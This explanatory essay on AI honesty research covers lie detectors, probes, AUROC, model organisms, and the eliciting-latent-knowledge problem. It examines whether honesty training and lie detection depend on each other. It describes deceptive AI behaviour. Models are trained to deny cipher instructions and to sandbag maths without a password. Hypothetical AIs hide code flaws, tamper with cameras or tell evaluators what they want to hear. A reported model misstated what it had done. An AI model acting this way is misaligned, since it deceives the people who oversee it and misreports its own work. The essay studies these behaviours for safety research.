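# Training AI honesty and detecting AI dishonesty: does each depend on the other?

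## Belief, truth, honesty and the tools used to train and test them

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions. A model sometimes gives a false answer because it has the fact wrong, and sometimes even though its answers to related questions show that it has the fact right. Research on AI honesty deals mostly with the second case. It aims to train models to report what they take to be true, and to detect when they don't. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) treats these two tasks as closely related, because an honest model could point out the lies of the model it came from, and a good enough lie detector could help train an honest model. Each task then seems to require the other to be finished first. Whether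 it does depends on what training can reward and what information a detector can use.

Companies already make release decisions on such grounds. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it had dropped the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests, according to Reuters in The Standard's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*. According to The Wall Street Journal in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model had shown more deception than its predecessor and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done.

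### Honest answers and truthful answers

A model's *belief* is what it represents as true, and the evidence for a belief is how the model answers and acts across contexts. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France will say so when asked directly. It will also give directions to Paris when someone in the south of France asks the way to the capital, an example from *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). It is disputed whether models have beliefs in any fuller sense, and philosophers have no agreed theory of belief that could settle the question.

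An answer is *honest* if it reports what the model believes, even if the belief is wrong, and *truthful* if it is true, even if the model doesn't believe it. Suppose an engineer asks a model whether a bridge is safe, and the bridge is unsafe.

| The model believes | The model says | Honest? | Truthful? | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | "unsafe" | yes | yes | an honest, correct answer |
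| unsafe | "safe" | no | no | an ordinary lie |
| safe | "safe" | yes | no | an honest mistake |
| safe | "unsafe" | no | yes | a lie that happens to be true |

An honest statement can be false. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. When they are wrong, his call is wrong too, but it is honest, and nobody in his position could have done better. A lie can also turn out to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) recounts Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the man is with his cousins. The comrade is in fact in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there.

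Two people could grade the model's answers about the bridge. An inspector who has examined the bridge, but doesn't know what the model believes, passes every answer of "unsafe". A colleague who can somehow read the model's beliefs, but knows nothing about the bridge, passes every answer that matches them. Their grades agree whenever the model's belief is correct. If the model mistakenly believes the bridge is safe, they disagree on every answer. The inspector fails the model when it honestly says "safe" and passes it when it lies and says "unsafe".

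*Truthful AI* (2021), a long paper on standards for what AI systems may assert, puts this into logic with the help of a third property, being *undeluded*. For every statement S:

- Honest: if the system states S, it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, S is true.
- Truthful: if the system states S, S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is also truthful, because it says only what it believes and believes only what is true. A truthful system is not necessarily honest, since it can say something true without believing it. A system that believes nothing and says nothing trivially meets all three conditions, so a developer who wants honesty also has to ask for answers.

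Beliefs come in degrees, which the table doesn't show. Friedl and colleagues handle this by defining an answer as honest if, given what the model observes, it assigns that answer at least as much probability as any alternative. A model that puts "unsafe" at 60 per cent and "safe" at 40 is therefore honest if it says "unsafe". If the engineer asked how likely the bridge was to be unsafe, the definition would need adapting, and the honest reply would presumably be 60 per cent.

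### What counts as a lie

Wang and colleagues define a *lie* as a statement that the model believes to be false, which is wider than the everyday definition. If a user asks a model to give a wrong answer to "What is the capital of France?" and it replies "Toronto", the model has lied, although it has hardly tried to fool anyone. A model that generally knows the capital but names the wrong city in a moment of confusion has also lied. They chose this definition because it covers the false statements that someone with access to the model could in principle catch without outside knowledge. If the model itself has the fact wrong, comparing its statement with its beliefs cannot expose the error.

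Ren and colleagues add the condition that the speaker must intend the listener to accept the statement as true, which follows the traditional definition in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a sizeable group of philosophers rejects this condition. One of their cases is a witness who gives false testimony out of fear of the defendant but doesn't intend anyone to believe it. They argue that the witness still lies. *Truthful AI* instead removes belief from the definition, on the grounds that it was unclear how to ascribe beliefs to the AI systems of 2021. It defines an AI lie as a false statement that has been strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth.

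The disagreement over intent matters less in experiments than it might. Ren and colleagues write scenarios in which a false answer would plausibly mislead somebody, and they don't test for intent separately. They measure the gap between what a model says under pressure and what it says without pressure, which is roughly what an experimenter using the wider definition would measure too.

Misleading truths fall outside all of these definitions. Suppose the model believes a flood has undermined the bridge since its last inspection, but answers, correctly, "It passed its last inspection." Philosophers call this a *palter*. It may do as much harm as a lie, but a perfect lie detector would not flag it.

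### How training shapes answers

In *pretraining*, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection. For each passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training program then adjusts the model's *parameters*, which are billions of adjustable numbers, to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.7 if the model gave the right continuation a chance of one half, and about 4.6 if the chance was one in a hundred. The penalty depends on what people wrote, whether or not it is true. Where the collection repeats a superstition, a model does well by predicting the superstition. *Truthful AI* notes that GPT-3, a model from 2020, would repeat that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA,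 a test of such misconceptions, but still larger ones have since done better, as Ren and colleagues point out.

*Preference learning* comes later and trains the model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers commonly collect many such comparisons and use them to fit a second model, a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score. The fit treats the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)), so if A scores two points higher, the judge is expected to pick it about 88 per cent of the time. The assistant's training then favours high-scoring answers. Everything the reward model learns about quality comes from the judges' choices, so if they think the bridge is safe, the answer "safe" tends to win the comparison.

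In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a number called the *reward*, and the training program makes answers with high rewards more probable. The reward can come from a reward model, a person, or a program that runs the model's code against a set of tests. The *evaluator* is the person, model or program whose judgement sets the reward.

Reward follows what the evaluator approves, because an evaluator can base its judgement only on what it observes. For an evaluator who is sincerely doing its best, Friedl and colleagues set the reward at 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's own best guess and 0 otherwise. This rule doesn't take the model's belief into account. In the bridge example, an engineer who wrongly thinks the bridge is safe rewards the ordinary lie and the honest mistake equally, and gives nothing for the honest, correct answer. An engineer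 who is right about the bridge rewards the honest, correct answer, but also the lie that happens to be true. A reliable evaluator still rewards answers for matching its own guess, but this gives the model some reason to report what it believes, because the model's best guess is its best chance of matching the truth.

### Reading a model's internal state

As a network processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for each piece of the text. Activations depend on the input, unlike parameters, which stay fixed after training. So if a model represents the bridge as unsafe while writing "safe", the activations are the natural place to look for that representation.

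A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers fit to activations. Most are linear. The researchers take statements whose truth they already know, run each one through the model, and record the activations at a chosen layer. A standard statistical procedure, logistic regression, then finds one weight for each number in the list such that the weighted sum comes out high for true statements and low for false ones. For a new statement the probe computes the same sum:

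score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are the activations, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. If true and false statements separate along it, researchers call it a *truth direction*. Fitting the probe does not change the model. The procedure's weakness is that it will use any feature that separates the true examples from the false ones. If most of the false statements in the collection happened to contain the word "not", a probe could score well by tracking negation.

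### Scoring a lie detector

A *lie detector* is any method that scores how likely a model's statement is to be a lie. The method can be a probe or simply a prompt. Wang and colleagues, for example, show a model a transcript and ask it for a score between 1 and 100. The table below shows the results of testing an invented detector, which scores answers from 1 to 4, on 100 lies and 100 honest answers.

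| Score | Lies | Honest answers | True positive rate if this score or higher counts as a flag | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 5 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 95% | 50% |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 100% | 100% |

The *true positive rate* is the share of lies that the detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of honest answers that it flags. Whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold. Flagging only the 4s catches half the lies, with 5 false alarms, while flagging the 3s as well catches 80 lies, with 20 false alarms.

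*AUROC* sums up the detector without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random lie gets a higher score than a random honest answer, with ties counting half. The trial allows 10,000 pairings of a lie with an honest answer. The lie scores higher in 7,900 of them and the two tie in 1,400, so the AUROC is (7,900 + 700)/10,000, or 0.86. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", the curve that plots one rate against the other.)

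Small choices in method can change a probe's measured performance considerably. Wang and colleagues fitted probes to Claude Haiku 3.5, using paired examples that instructed the model to be honest or dishonest, and tested them on lies told in role-play. Averaging the probe's score over the whole answer gave an AUROC of 0.696. Reading only the last piece of the answer raised the best result to 0.816. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had earlier reported 0.964 with a different model.

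A detector with a respectable AUROC can still be a poor alarm when lies are rare. If the invented detector scores 10,000 answers, of which 100 are lies, flagging the 3s and 4s catches 80 lies and raises 1,980 false alarms, so about one flag in 26 is a lie. Flagging only the 4s improves that to about one in 11 but misses half the lies. Wang and colleagues ran their own detectors on replies to ordinary user requests, and most of the detectors flagged around 5 per cent of the replies. They could not tell how good this result was, because some of the flagged replies did contain errors and nobody knew the right rate.

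### Model organisms

To calculate any of these rates, researchers need answers already labeled as lies or honest statements, and everyday model output doesn't come with those labels. They therefore build *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault, and test whether a method finds it. The term comes from biology, where it refers to species such as fruit flies and laboratory mice.

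Wang and colleagues made one by *fine-tuning* Claude Sonnet 3.7, which means training it further on chosen examples. They trained it to obey instructions written in a simple letter-shifting cipher, and to deny knowing of any such instruction when a user asked. Someone who cannot read the cipher cannot tell from the denial alone that it is false. The model shows that it can read the instruction by following it, for example by writing its reply as a series of live news updates. The experimenters know the cipher, so they can mark each denial as a lie and count how many a detector catches.

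The known fault is sometimes less clear-cut. Another of their models gives weak answers to mathematics problems unless the prompt contains a password. They concede that without the password the model might believe its wrong answers, or have no settled belief at all, but they think it mostly recognises the errors. Part of their evidence is that, still without the password, it separates true from false solutions fairly well when shown them, with an AUROC of 0.87.

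## The circular argument, premise by premise

Suppose a model writes software for a bank and puts a security flaw in it that nobody at the bank can find. An engineer asks the model whether the code has a hidden flaw, and it answers "no". Wang and colleagues meant their cipher experiment to represent cases like this, in which the model knows something that would expose its lie and its overseers don't. The engineer would be content with either a model that answers "yes" or a detector that flags the "no".

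### Why solving one task might be enough

With an honest version of the model, she could build the detector. She would show the honest version the code and the original model's answer, and ask whether the answer was false. The honest version would need to keep the original's knowledge, because it couldn't report the flaw if the extra training had also erased its knowledge of it.

With a detector, she could train the model to be honest by running the detector on each answer during training and cutting the reward of any answer it flagged. Wang and colleagues, writing for Claude's developer Anthropic in November 2025, describe both conversions, but say this one requires a detector robust enough to train against. Otherwise, training would reinforce any lie the detector misses. They did not test this conversion and were unsure whether it would be practical.

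If both conversions work, a developer who solves either problem also gets the solution to the other. The dependence is circular only if solving each problem is also *necessary* for solving the other, which requires a separate argument.

### The four premises

- P1: Training a model to be honest requires a signal that favours honest answers over dishonest ones.
- P2: Where the evaluator cannot check the fact, the signal must come from recognising what the model believes.
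- P3: The only sources of information about a model's beliefs are its reports and its internals.
- P4: Reports count as evidence only if the model is honest, and researchers must fit or validate any reader of internals on cases where they already know the model's beliefs.
- Conclusion: Each task needs the other done first.

"Internals" means the activations and anything else researchers can compute from inside the network. A probe is one reader of internals.

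At the bank, training needs to reward "yes" over "no" (P1). The reviewers can't see the flaw, so they would have to know that the model believes it is there (P2). They can ask the model or look inside it (P3). If they ask, they get another "no" from a model whose honesty they doubt. To look inside with a probe, they need examples of the model lying and telling the truth about flaws, and whoever labels those examples must already know what the model believed each time (P4). So the training requires a detector that they can't build without an honest model.

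### How strong is the dependence?

The word "needs" in the conclusion could mean at least three things.

- *Deadlock*: neither task can begin until the other is complete.
- *Mutual need*: each task requires some progress on the other, but partial progress will do.
- *Mutual help*: either task could succeed alone, and progress on one makes the other easier.

Only deadlock would make the project hopeless. Mutual help involves no circular dependence. Under mutual need, developers could alternate between using a somewhat honest model to build a rough detector and using that detector to train a more honest model, as long as each round gained more than it lost.

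**P1** is hard to deny for training that works by reward. If the model gives the honest answer with probability p, and honest answers earn a reward of h while lies earn l, the average reward is ph + (1 − p)l. Raising p changes that average at a rate of h − l. If the two rewards are equal, the reward doesn't push the model in either direction. If the reviewers prefer to hear that their code is safe, h − l is negative and training makes the lie more likely.

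However, h − l only has to be positive, which doesn't take a perfect detector. Suppose the reviewers' preference gives a lie a bonus of b, and the engineer subtracts a penalty c from every answer that the detector flags. If the detector flags a share t of lies and a share f of honest answers, then

h − l = c(t − f) − b

The invented detector from the previous section flagged 80 per cent of lies and 20 per cent of honest answers at its looser threshold. With those rates, honest answers get more reward on average than lies if the penalty is above about 1.7 times the bonus. But t can change during training. If the model finds a kind of lie that the detector flags only 20 per cent of the time, t − f falls to zero and no penalty is large enough.

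P1 therefore supports mutual need, and there is some experimental evidence for that reading. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) examines the effects of using a lie detector in training. According to *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary of the work from the research organisation FAR.AI, the models became honest under certain conditions, including a detector that caught a high share of lies and a strong penalty for drifting away from an honest original model. The detector helped make the models honest, but the training started with a model that already had some honesty.

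P1 also has a gap. It requires a signal that favours honest answers, but it doesn't require that signal to cover the question about the bank's code. The engineer could reward honesty on questions she can check and hope that it carries over. Even correct feedback might not be enough for this, because it may fail to separate telling the truth from telling the questioner what he thinks is true. As Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains, if the questioner never makes a mistake, an AI has no reason to prefer the truth, since both policies earn full marks.

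**P2** applies only where the evaluator cannot check the fact. The argument for it is that correct labels are scarce. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI guarding a diamond using plans too complicated for people to follow. They want to train a "reporter", an added part of the network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can label simple scenes in which they understand everything that happened, but they would often mislabel scenes in which the AI might have tampered with the camera.

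The engineer also has plenty of simple cases. She can plant flaws that she knows about, ask the model about them, and reward correct answers without knowing anything about its beliefs. A lie detector would help with these questions, but she doesn't need one. P2 supports mutual dependence only for flaws that nobody can find, and better testing tools would reduce their number.

Wang and colleagues built this restriction into their experiments. Techniques could not use labels or demonstrations that required understanding the test, so nobody could train a detector on decoded cipher messages. They could use labelled true and false statements about unrelated subjects, and examples of honest behaviour in other settings. These rules are consistent with P2 on the hard questions but still let techniques use the gap in P1.

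Someone who thinks the evaluator should judge statements and ignore beliefs will reject P2. *Truthful AI* takes this position, but it also recognises that people will eventually be unable to judge some statements, much as a hunter-gatherer would struggle to evaluate the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. It suggests two strategies for that stage: having AI systems assist the human judges, and building more transparent systems whose truthfulness or honesty can be measured with something like a lie detector test. The second strategy brings back P3 and P4.

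**P3** is too narrow because it leaves out what a model does. A model might tell the engineer that the code is safe, then go straight to the flaw when another user asks it to break into a copy of the bank's system. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider this kind of contradiction between action and statement the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent, and suggest that coding agents may be better subjects than models that only chat. In a pure conversation there is little difference between acting and speaking, so an observer who catches a model in a contradiction may be unable to tell which statement reflected its real belief.

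A model's actions are also ambiguous evidence of what it believes. People infer an animal's beliefs from its behaviour by assuming they know what it wants. If a hungry dog ignores a bowl, it probably hasn't noticed the food. Smith and colleagues point out that with language models, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain. If the bank's model never touches the flawed part of the code, it may want to keep the flaw secret, or it may not know the flaw exists.

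P3 also omits evidence from a model's history. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) lists several ways to verify a model's beliefs, including evidence of how someone gave it a belief, for example by stating a fact in the prompt or training the model on it. A developer who told the model about the flaw has some reason to think the model knows. But models don't always believe what they are told, particularly if it is implausible, and Smith and colleagues argue that checking whether training produced a belief raises the same difficulties as checking any other belief.

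P3 creates no dependence by itself. It is meant to rule out ways around P4, but it rules out only some of them. When a model takes actions or its history is known, detection can begin before anyone has an honest model, so there is no deadlock in those cases.

**P4** makes two claims, and the one about reports is false if read literally. A report is evidence of what a model believes whenever the model is more likely to give it under one belief than under another. Suppose the bank's model reports a flaw 5 per cent of the time when it believes there is one, and 1 per cent of the time when it believes there isn't. It lies in 95 per cent of the cases where it believes there is a flaw, but a single report of a flaw still multiplies the odds that it believes in one by five. Over 20 independent attempts, it would report a flaw at least once about 64 per cent of the time if it believed there was one,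 and about 18 per cent of the time if it believed there wasn't.

Less direct questions may reveal more. *How to catch an AI liar* describes a detector based on the idea that a model will answer certain follow-up questions differently if it has just lied. After the conversation, the researchers ask a fixed set of yes/no questions and feed the answers into a logistic regression. This can work without a confession, as long as the answers differ in some regular way.

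A careful enough liar could remove the difference. Smith and colleagues accept that questioning a model and checking that its answers agree across rephrasings is often enough to find out what it believes, but they warn that this may fail when the model is keeping up a lie. If the bank's model denies the flaw every time and keeps all its other answers consistent with the denial, its reports carry no information. With a less careful model, somebody still has to find out what the regular difference is. The 5 and 1 per cent in my example and the labels for the logistic regression would have to come from cases where the experimenter already knew what the model believed.

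I think P4's claim about methods that read a model's internals is the strongest part of the argument. A method might find a truth direction without labels, but the engineer would still want to check that the direction tracked this model's beliefs before relying on it. Smith and colleagues argue that evaluating a deception detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the field currently lacks the examples it needs.

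Some known cases are easy to get. If a model has no apparent reason to lie about the capital of France, researchers can take its answer as its belief. This assumes honesty, though only on easy questions, so it supports the view that honesty training and lie detection depend on each other. Whether easy questions suffice depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", in which a detector is one auditing tool among many and a moderate signal is useful, from a "strong hope", in which it supports high-confidence claims about what a model believes. An engineer choosing which answers to investigate further needs only the weak hope. To certify that there is less than a 5 per cent chance that the model believes its code is flawed, she needs evidence that the detector works on capable models that are keeping up a lie. Getting that evidence requires verifying what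 those models believe, which Cooney and colleagues observe is itself a form of lie detection.

The argument comes closest to deadlock here. A detector developed on simple lies might also work on the hard ones, and Smith and colleagues don't claim that it would fail. They argue that nobody can currently test it, and a company needs good evidence before it does something as costly as pausing a deployment. Any deadlock would therefore be in *knowing* that a detector works. People could still build one, and Wang and colleagues found that models could recognise many of their own lies even without honesty training.

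### Ways out

For questions nobody can check, then, the four premises support the view that training honesty and detecting dishonesty each depend on the other. For high-confidence claims about hard cases, the result is close to deadlock. Each proposal below tries to break the circle by denying or limiting one premise. In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, in the hope that the judge can spot a bad argument even if he couldn't have found the truth alone.

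| Proposed exit | Premise it denies or limits | What the engineer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Training for truth | Denies P2 | Reward answers for being correct about the code, whatever the model believes |
| Debate | Denies P2 | Have one model argue that the code is flawed and another that it is safe, then reward the side that persuades the judge |
| Notions of truth from pretraining | Limits P1 | Draw on what the model learned about truth before anyone rewarded its answers |
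| Honesty that spreads from checkable cases | Limits P1 | Reward honesty on questions she can check, and rely on it carrying over to the hidden flaw |
| Inferring beliefs from actions | Denies P3 | Watch whether the model exploits or works around the flaw |
| Consistency checks | Denies P4, on reports | Ask many related questions and look for answers that don't fit the denial |
| Unsupervised truth directions | Denies P4, on internals | Search the activations for a direction that behaves as truth should, without labelled examples |

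## Why correct feedback can still train a model to say what its evaluator believes

An obvious response to the gap in P1 is to reward correct answers to questions people can check and hope that honesty carries over to the rest. Christiano and colleagues start from this plan and explain how it could fail even if every label is correct. The general problem, which they call *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), is getting a model to report what it knows about facts hidden from the person asking.

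### The diamond in the vault

In their thought experiment, a building called the SmartVault holds a diamond and is full of sensors and machinery. An AI operates the machinery. Part of the AI is a *predictor*, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The AI runs many proposals through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate best.

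Many of these plans are too complicated for a person to follow, so people have to judge them by the footage. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or puts a screen in front of the camera, can produce footage that looks just as good as the footage from a plan that protects the diamond. Extra cameras would expose some of these plans, but not one that fools all the cameras.

If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, something in its calculation has to account for the fake. Christiano and colleagues therefore add the reporter and ask it whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. They take the training questions from scenes in which a much weaker AI runs the vault. That AI may also tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that people notice and label the scene correctly.

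### Two reporters with the same score

To work out what the reporter might learn, they suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with *Bayes nets*, which are networks of facts linked by arrows, where each fact's probability depends on the facts that point to it. The people's net has an entry for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might have no such entry, and instead have one for every point in space, recording what is there.

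One possible reporter is the *direct translator*, which reads the predictor's entries and converts them into the people's terms. To report where the diamond is, it searches the points in space until it finds the diamond, then checks which of the people's options includes that point. The other is the *human simulator*, which takes only the actions and the predicted footage and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. Friedl and colleagues call it an *evaluation simulator*, because the evaluator need not be a person.

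In the training scenes, people always reach the right conclusion, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. They disagree only when a plan fools people. If the AI has swapped the diamond for a convincing fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is still there.

This exposes an ambiguity in P1, which could mean that the training signal favours honest answers or that it favours an honest *policy* (a rule for choosing answers across all questions). The honest answer earns more than a lie on every training question, but the model learns a policy, and the honest policy earns no more than the simulator's.

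*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a forum post, warns against reading "simulator" as a model that sets out to imitate people. It adds that many other bad reporters would also fit the training data. For example, a reporter might learn to reason for itself just well enough to answer all the training questions correctly. Excluding the simulator would therefore not guarantee an honest reporter.

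### Why the simulator may be easier to learn

When two policies score equally well in training, the result depends on which is easier to find. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that the translator would be easier, because the predictor already contains the information about what happened and the reporter only has to put it into words, while the simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning about the scene.

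That suggests penalising complexity. The simulator needs a description of how people think, while the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's terms into ours. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor grows and represents the world in less familiar ways, whereas the description of human thinking stays the same size. Suppose that description takes a billion numbers, and the dictionary has to cover 10,000 human concepts. At 50,000 numbers per concept the dictionary takes 500 million, and the penalty favours the translator. With a larger predictor that needs 200,000 per concept, it takes two billion, and the penalty favours the simulator. (The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

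Another remedy is to improve the labels. A person could operate the vault herself, try to fool other people, and then label the footage using what she knows. Suppose she exploits one of the camera's 100 software vulnerabilities. A viewer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and wrongly concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this viewer gives the wrong answer, while the translator gives the right one.

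The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more careful viewer who checks for all 100 vulnerabilities. Its answers match every label the operator can produce, but it still fails if the AI later corrupts the camera's memory through a physical effect in its transistors that no person understands.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) uses a similar remedy with language models. The method trains an honest persona to reveal what the model knows. If a reviewer who saw only the model's output could have written the training data, the easiest thing to learn would be to imitate that reviewer. So the data come from a second model that sees both a biased and an unbiased set of instructions, and sees which set produced each response. This penalises imitation of an uninformed reviewer, but doesn't obviously penalise imitation of an informed one, who would recognise the planted biases and might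 still miss others.

Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising computation time. An honest translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, which should save more time as the predictor grows. In their counterexample, the training scenes call for only easy human reasoning. Simulating that reasoning would take a small, fixed amount of computation, while the amount needed for translation could keep rising. They did not rule out a cleverly chosen set of scenes in which honest translation would take less computation than simulation.

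These counterexamples show how a proposal could fail, without predicting that it will. The three researchers reject a proposal as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want a method that works however capable models become. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that such a method exists.

### Truthfulness and honesty in a diagram

Friedl and colleagues express the problem mathematically using *causal influence diagrams*, which are made of points joined by arrows. Each point stands for a fact about the world, a decision, or the reward. An arrow from one fact to another means the first influences the second. Arrows into a decision show what the model can observe when it decides, and arrows into the reward show what the reward depends on.

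In one of their examples, a model reads weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, then answers questions about the weather. Sunshine influences these measurements, but no instrument records it. The diagram therefore has arrows from sunshine to the measurements but none from sunshine to the reward. Developers can use the reports to grade answers about rainfall but not answers about sunshine.

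We need two diagrams to express truthfulness and honesty in this notation, one of the world as it is and one of the world as the model believes it to be. Let Y be the fact in question and o be everything the model observes. An answer y is truthful if Y = y in the first diagram. Under the best-guess definition, y is honest if P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every alternative y′, where P is the probability according to the second diagram. A policy is truthful if all its answers are truthful, and likewise for honesty.

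Rewarding true answers encourages honesty in this sense, because a model then does best by giving its best guess. Economists and forecasters use related schemes called proper scoring rules, which pay people according to the outcome so that they do best by stating their real probabilities. But these schemes work only if someone learns the outcome and pays for each forecast. Friedl and colleagues point out that ELK requires something harder, a model that stays honest when nobody will reward it.

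Theorem 4.1 gives the conditions under which the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. The model's observation o must leave only one possible value of Y. The referee whose linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time doesn't meet this condition. The model must also reach a threshold of capability. A second referee in the paper has all the information he needs, because his linesmen are never wrong, but he honestly overrules a correct call because he believes someone has bribed them.

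The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, two of the co-authors. The theorem implies that a model which performs almost perfectly under every change in circumstances must have an almost correct diagram of the world. The model's *regret*, δ, is the average reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. When δ is small, the model gives the true answer a probability of at least 1 − Cδ, for some constant C. If C were 10, that probability would be above one half for any regret below 0.05, so the truth would be the model's best guess.

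Theorem 4.1 holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one reward, provided that the best policy varies with circumstances and that the answer doesn't change the other facts the reward depends on. It also assumes that the model makes the best possible use of its diagram. This is a strong assumption for a real model reading a long program, because the model may fail to work out whether there is a flaw even when the code settles it.

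### A thousand correct labels

Friedl and colleagues apply this to a model that learns to judge whether code is correct. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 snippets, all correctly. After training, the model is given 100 more snippets, each with a flaw too subtle for her to notice, so she would pass them all. Suppose also that the model can now recognise every flaw.

| | Honest model | Evaluation simulator |
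|---|---|---|
| True answers on the 1,000 checked snippets | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True answers on the 100 deceptive snippets | 100 | 0 |
| Answers on those 100 that the engineer would mark correct | 0 | 100 |

The training scores don't distinguish the two models. In the proof, the honest model's goal gives a reward of 1 for stating the truth, and the simulator's gives a reward of 1 for matching the engineer's verdict. These goals have the same best policies wherever her verdict is true, as it is throughout training, but opposite best policies on the deceptive snippets.

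Theorem 5.2 generalises the example. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some outside it, and the training strategy is *indifferent* between *robustly capable* models, those with the best possible policy under every set of circumstances in training. Then the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model.

If the engineer now adds the 100 deceptive snippets to the training set and passes them all, the simulator and the honest model no longer tie. The simulator scores 1,100 out of 1,100 and the honest model scores 1,000. Theorem 5.1 covers this case. If the evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes during training, every robustly capable model is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the model's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Random slips aren't learnable. If the engineer pressed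 the wrong key 5 per cent of the time, the model couldn't predict when, so its best guess about her verdict would still be the truth, and honest answers would still score best on average.

Correcting some of the labels helps less than it seems to. Suppose 20 of the 100 flaws cause crashes, and the engineer relabels those snippets as flawed and drops the other 80. The honest model now scores 1,020, and a simulator of the engineer working unaided scores 1,000. But a simulator of the engineer with the crash reports also scores 1,020, even though it would still pass a snippet whose flaw never caused a crash.

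### How far the theorems reach

Theorem 5.1 has the stronger conclusion, but it applies to models that score as well as possible, and real training stops short of that. In the example, the model loses 100 of 1,100 points by being honest, which is a large incentive to learn the engineer's blind spot. If she made one learnable mistake in 10,000 labels, the incentive would be tiny, and training might never teach the model to reproduce the mistake. Christiano and colleagues expect training to tolerate some errors of this kind, provided that it would favour the honest reporter when given perfect labels. They also suggest ways to reduce errors, such as penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another is better, and rechecking the few labels that most affect the result.

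Theorem 5.2 shows that failure is possible but not how likely it is. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two models if, *for all the developers know*, it may produce either, and the theorem relies heavily on this definition. If the simulator has a perfect training score and the strategy is indifferent between models with perfect scores, it follows almost at once that the strategy may produce the simulator. The substantial part of the result is that the simulator ties for a perfect score. The paper's abstract states the conclusion more broadly, as though it covered every strategy that gives feedback only on behaviour, but the theorem doesn't cover a strategy known to favour honest models.

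Whether a training method counts as indifferent depends partly on what developers know, so a method might produce honest models every time and still count as indifferent because nobody has grounds to expect that it will. I therefore read the theorem mainly as a limit on what a developer can conclude from training scores. The engineer can't tell from a perfect score which model she has, however many snippets she labels correctly.

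The theorems also assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables. In the vault, this would mean that the predictor has its own variable for the diamond. Dropping the assumption would not make the engineer's strategy work, since the tie arises even when the two sides share every concept, but it would make honesty harder to define. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something that has no counterpart in one's model of the world, and they leave the question open.

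The most promising possible exception to P1 comes from the learner's own biases. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones. If honesty is the simplest rule that fits the labels, training may settle on it even though the simulator scores just as well. The push towards honesty would then come from the learner and not from any signal about its answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of the weaker model's errors. But it warns that simplicity can also work against honesty. "Agree with the user" is a very simple rule, and it fits much human feedback.

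In their own experiment, the researchers tried to steer what a small language model learned from bad feedback. They trained it to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while accepting one earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, a value that stood for how easily the evaluator could be swayed. Each prompt included a label describing this suggestibility. After training, the researchers set the label to zero, a value the model had never seen in training. Its rate of wrongly accepting answers averaged 21.6 per cent, compared with 47.9 per cent for models trained without labels.

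The average obscures differences among the nine training runs. Six learned to follow the label, and the other three kept agreeing with users much as the original model had, although the runs differed only in their random seed. Constant agreement lost points whenever s was below 1, so this isn't a clean test of tied policies. The task also involved nothing hidden from people, since they can add single digits. But the result shows that a model can sometimes extrapolate from flawed evaluators to a better one that was absent from training, and that whether it does can depend on chance.

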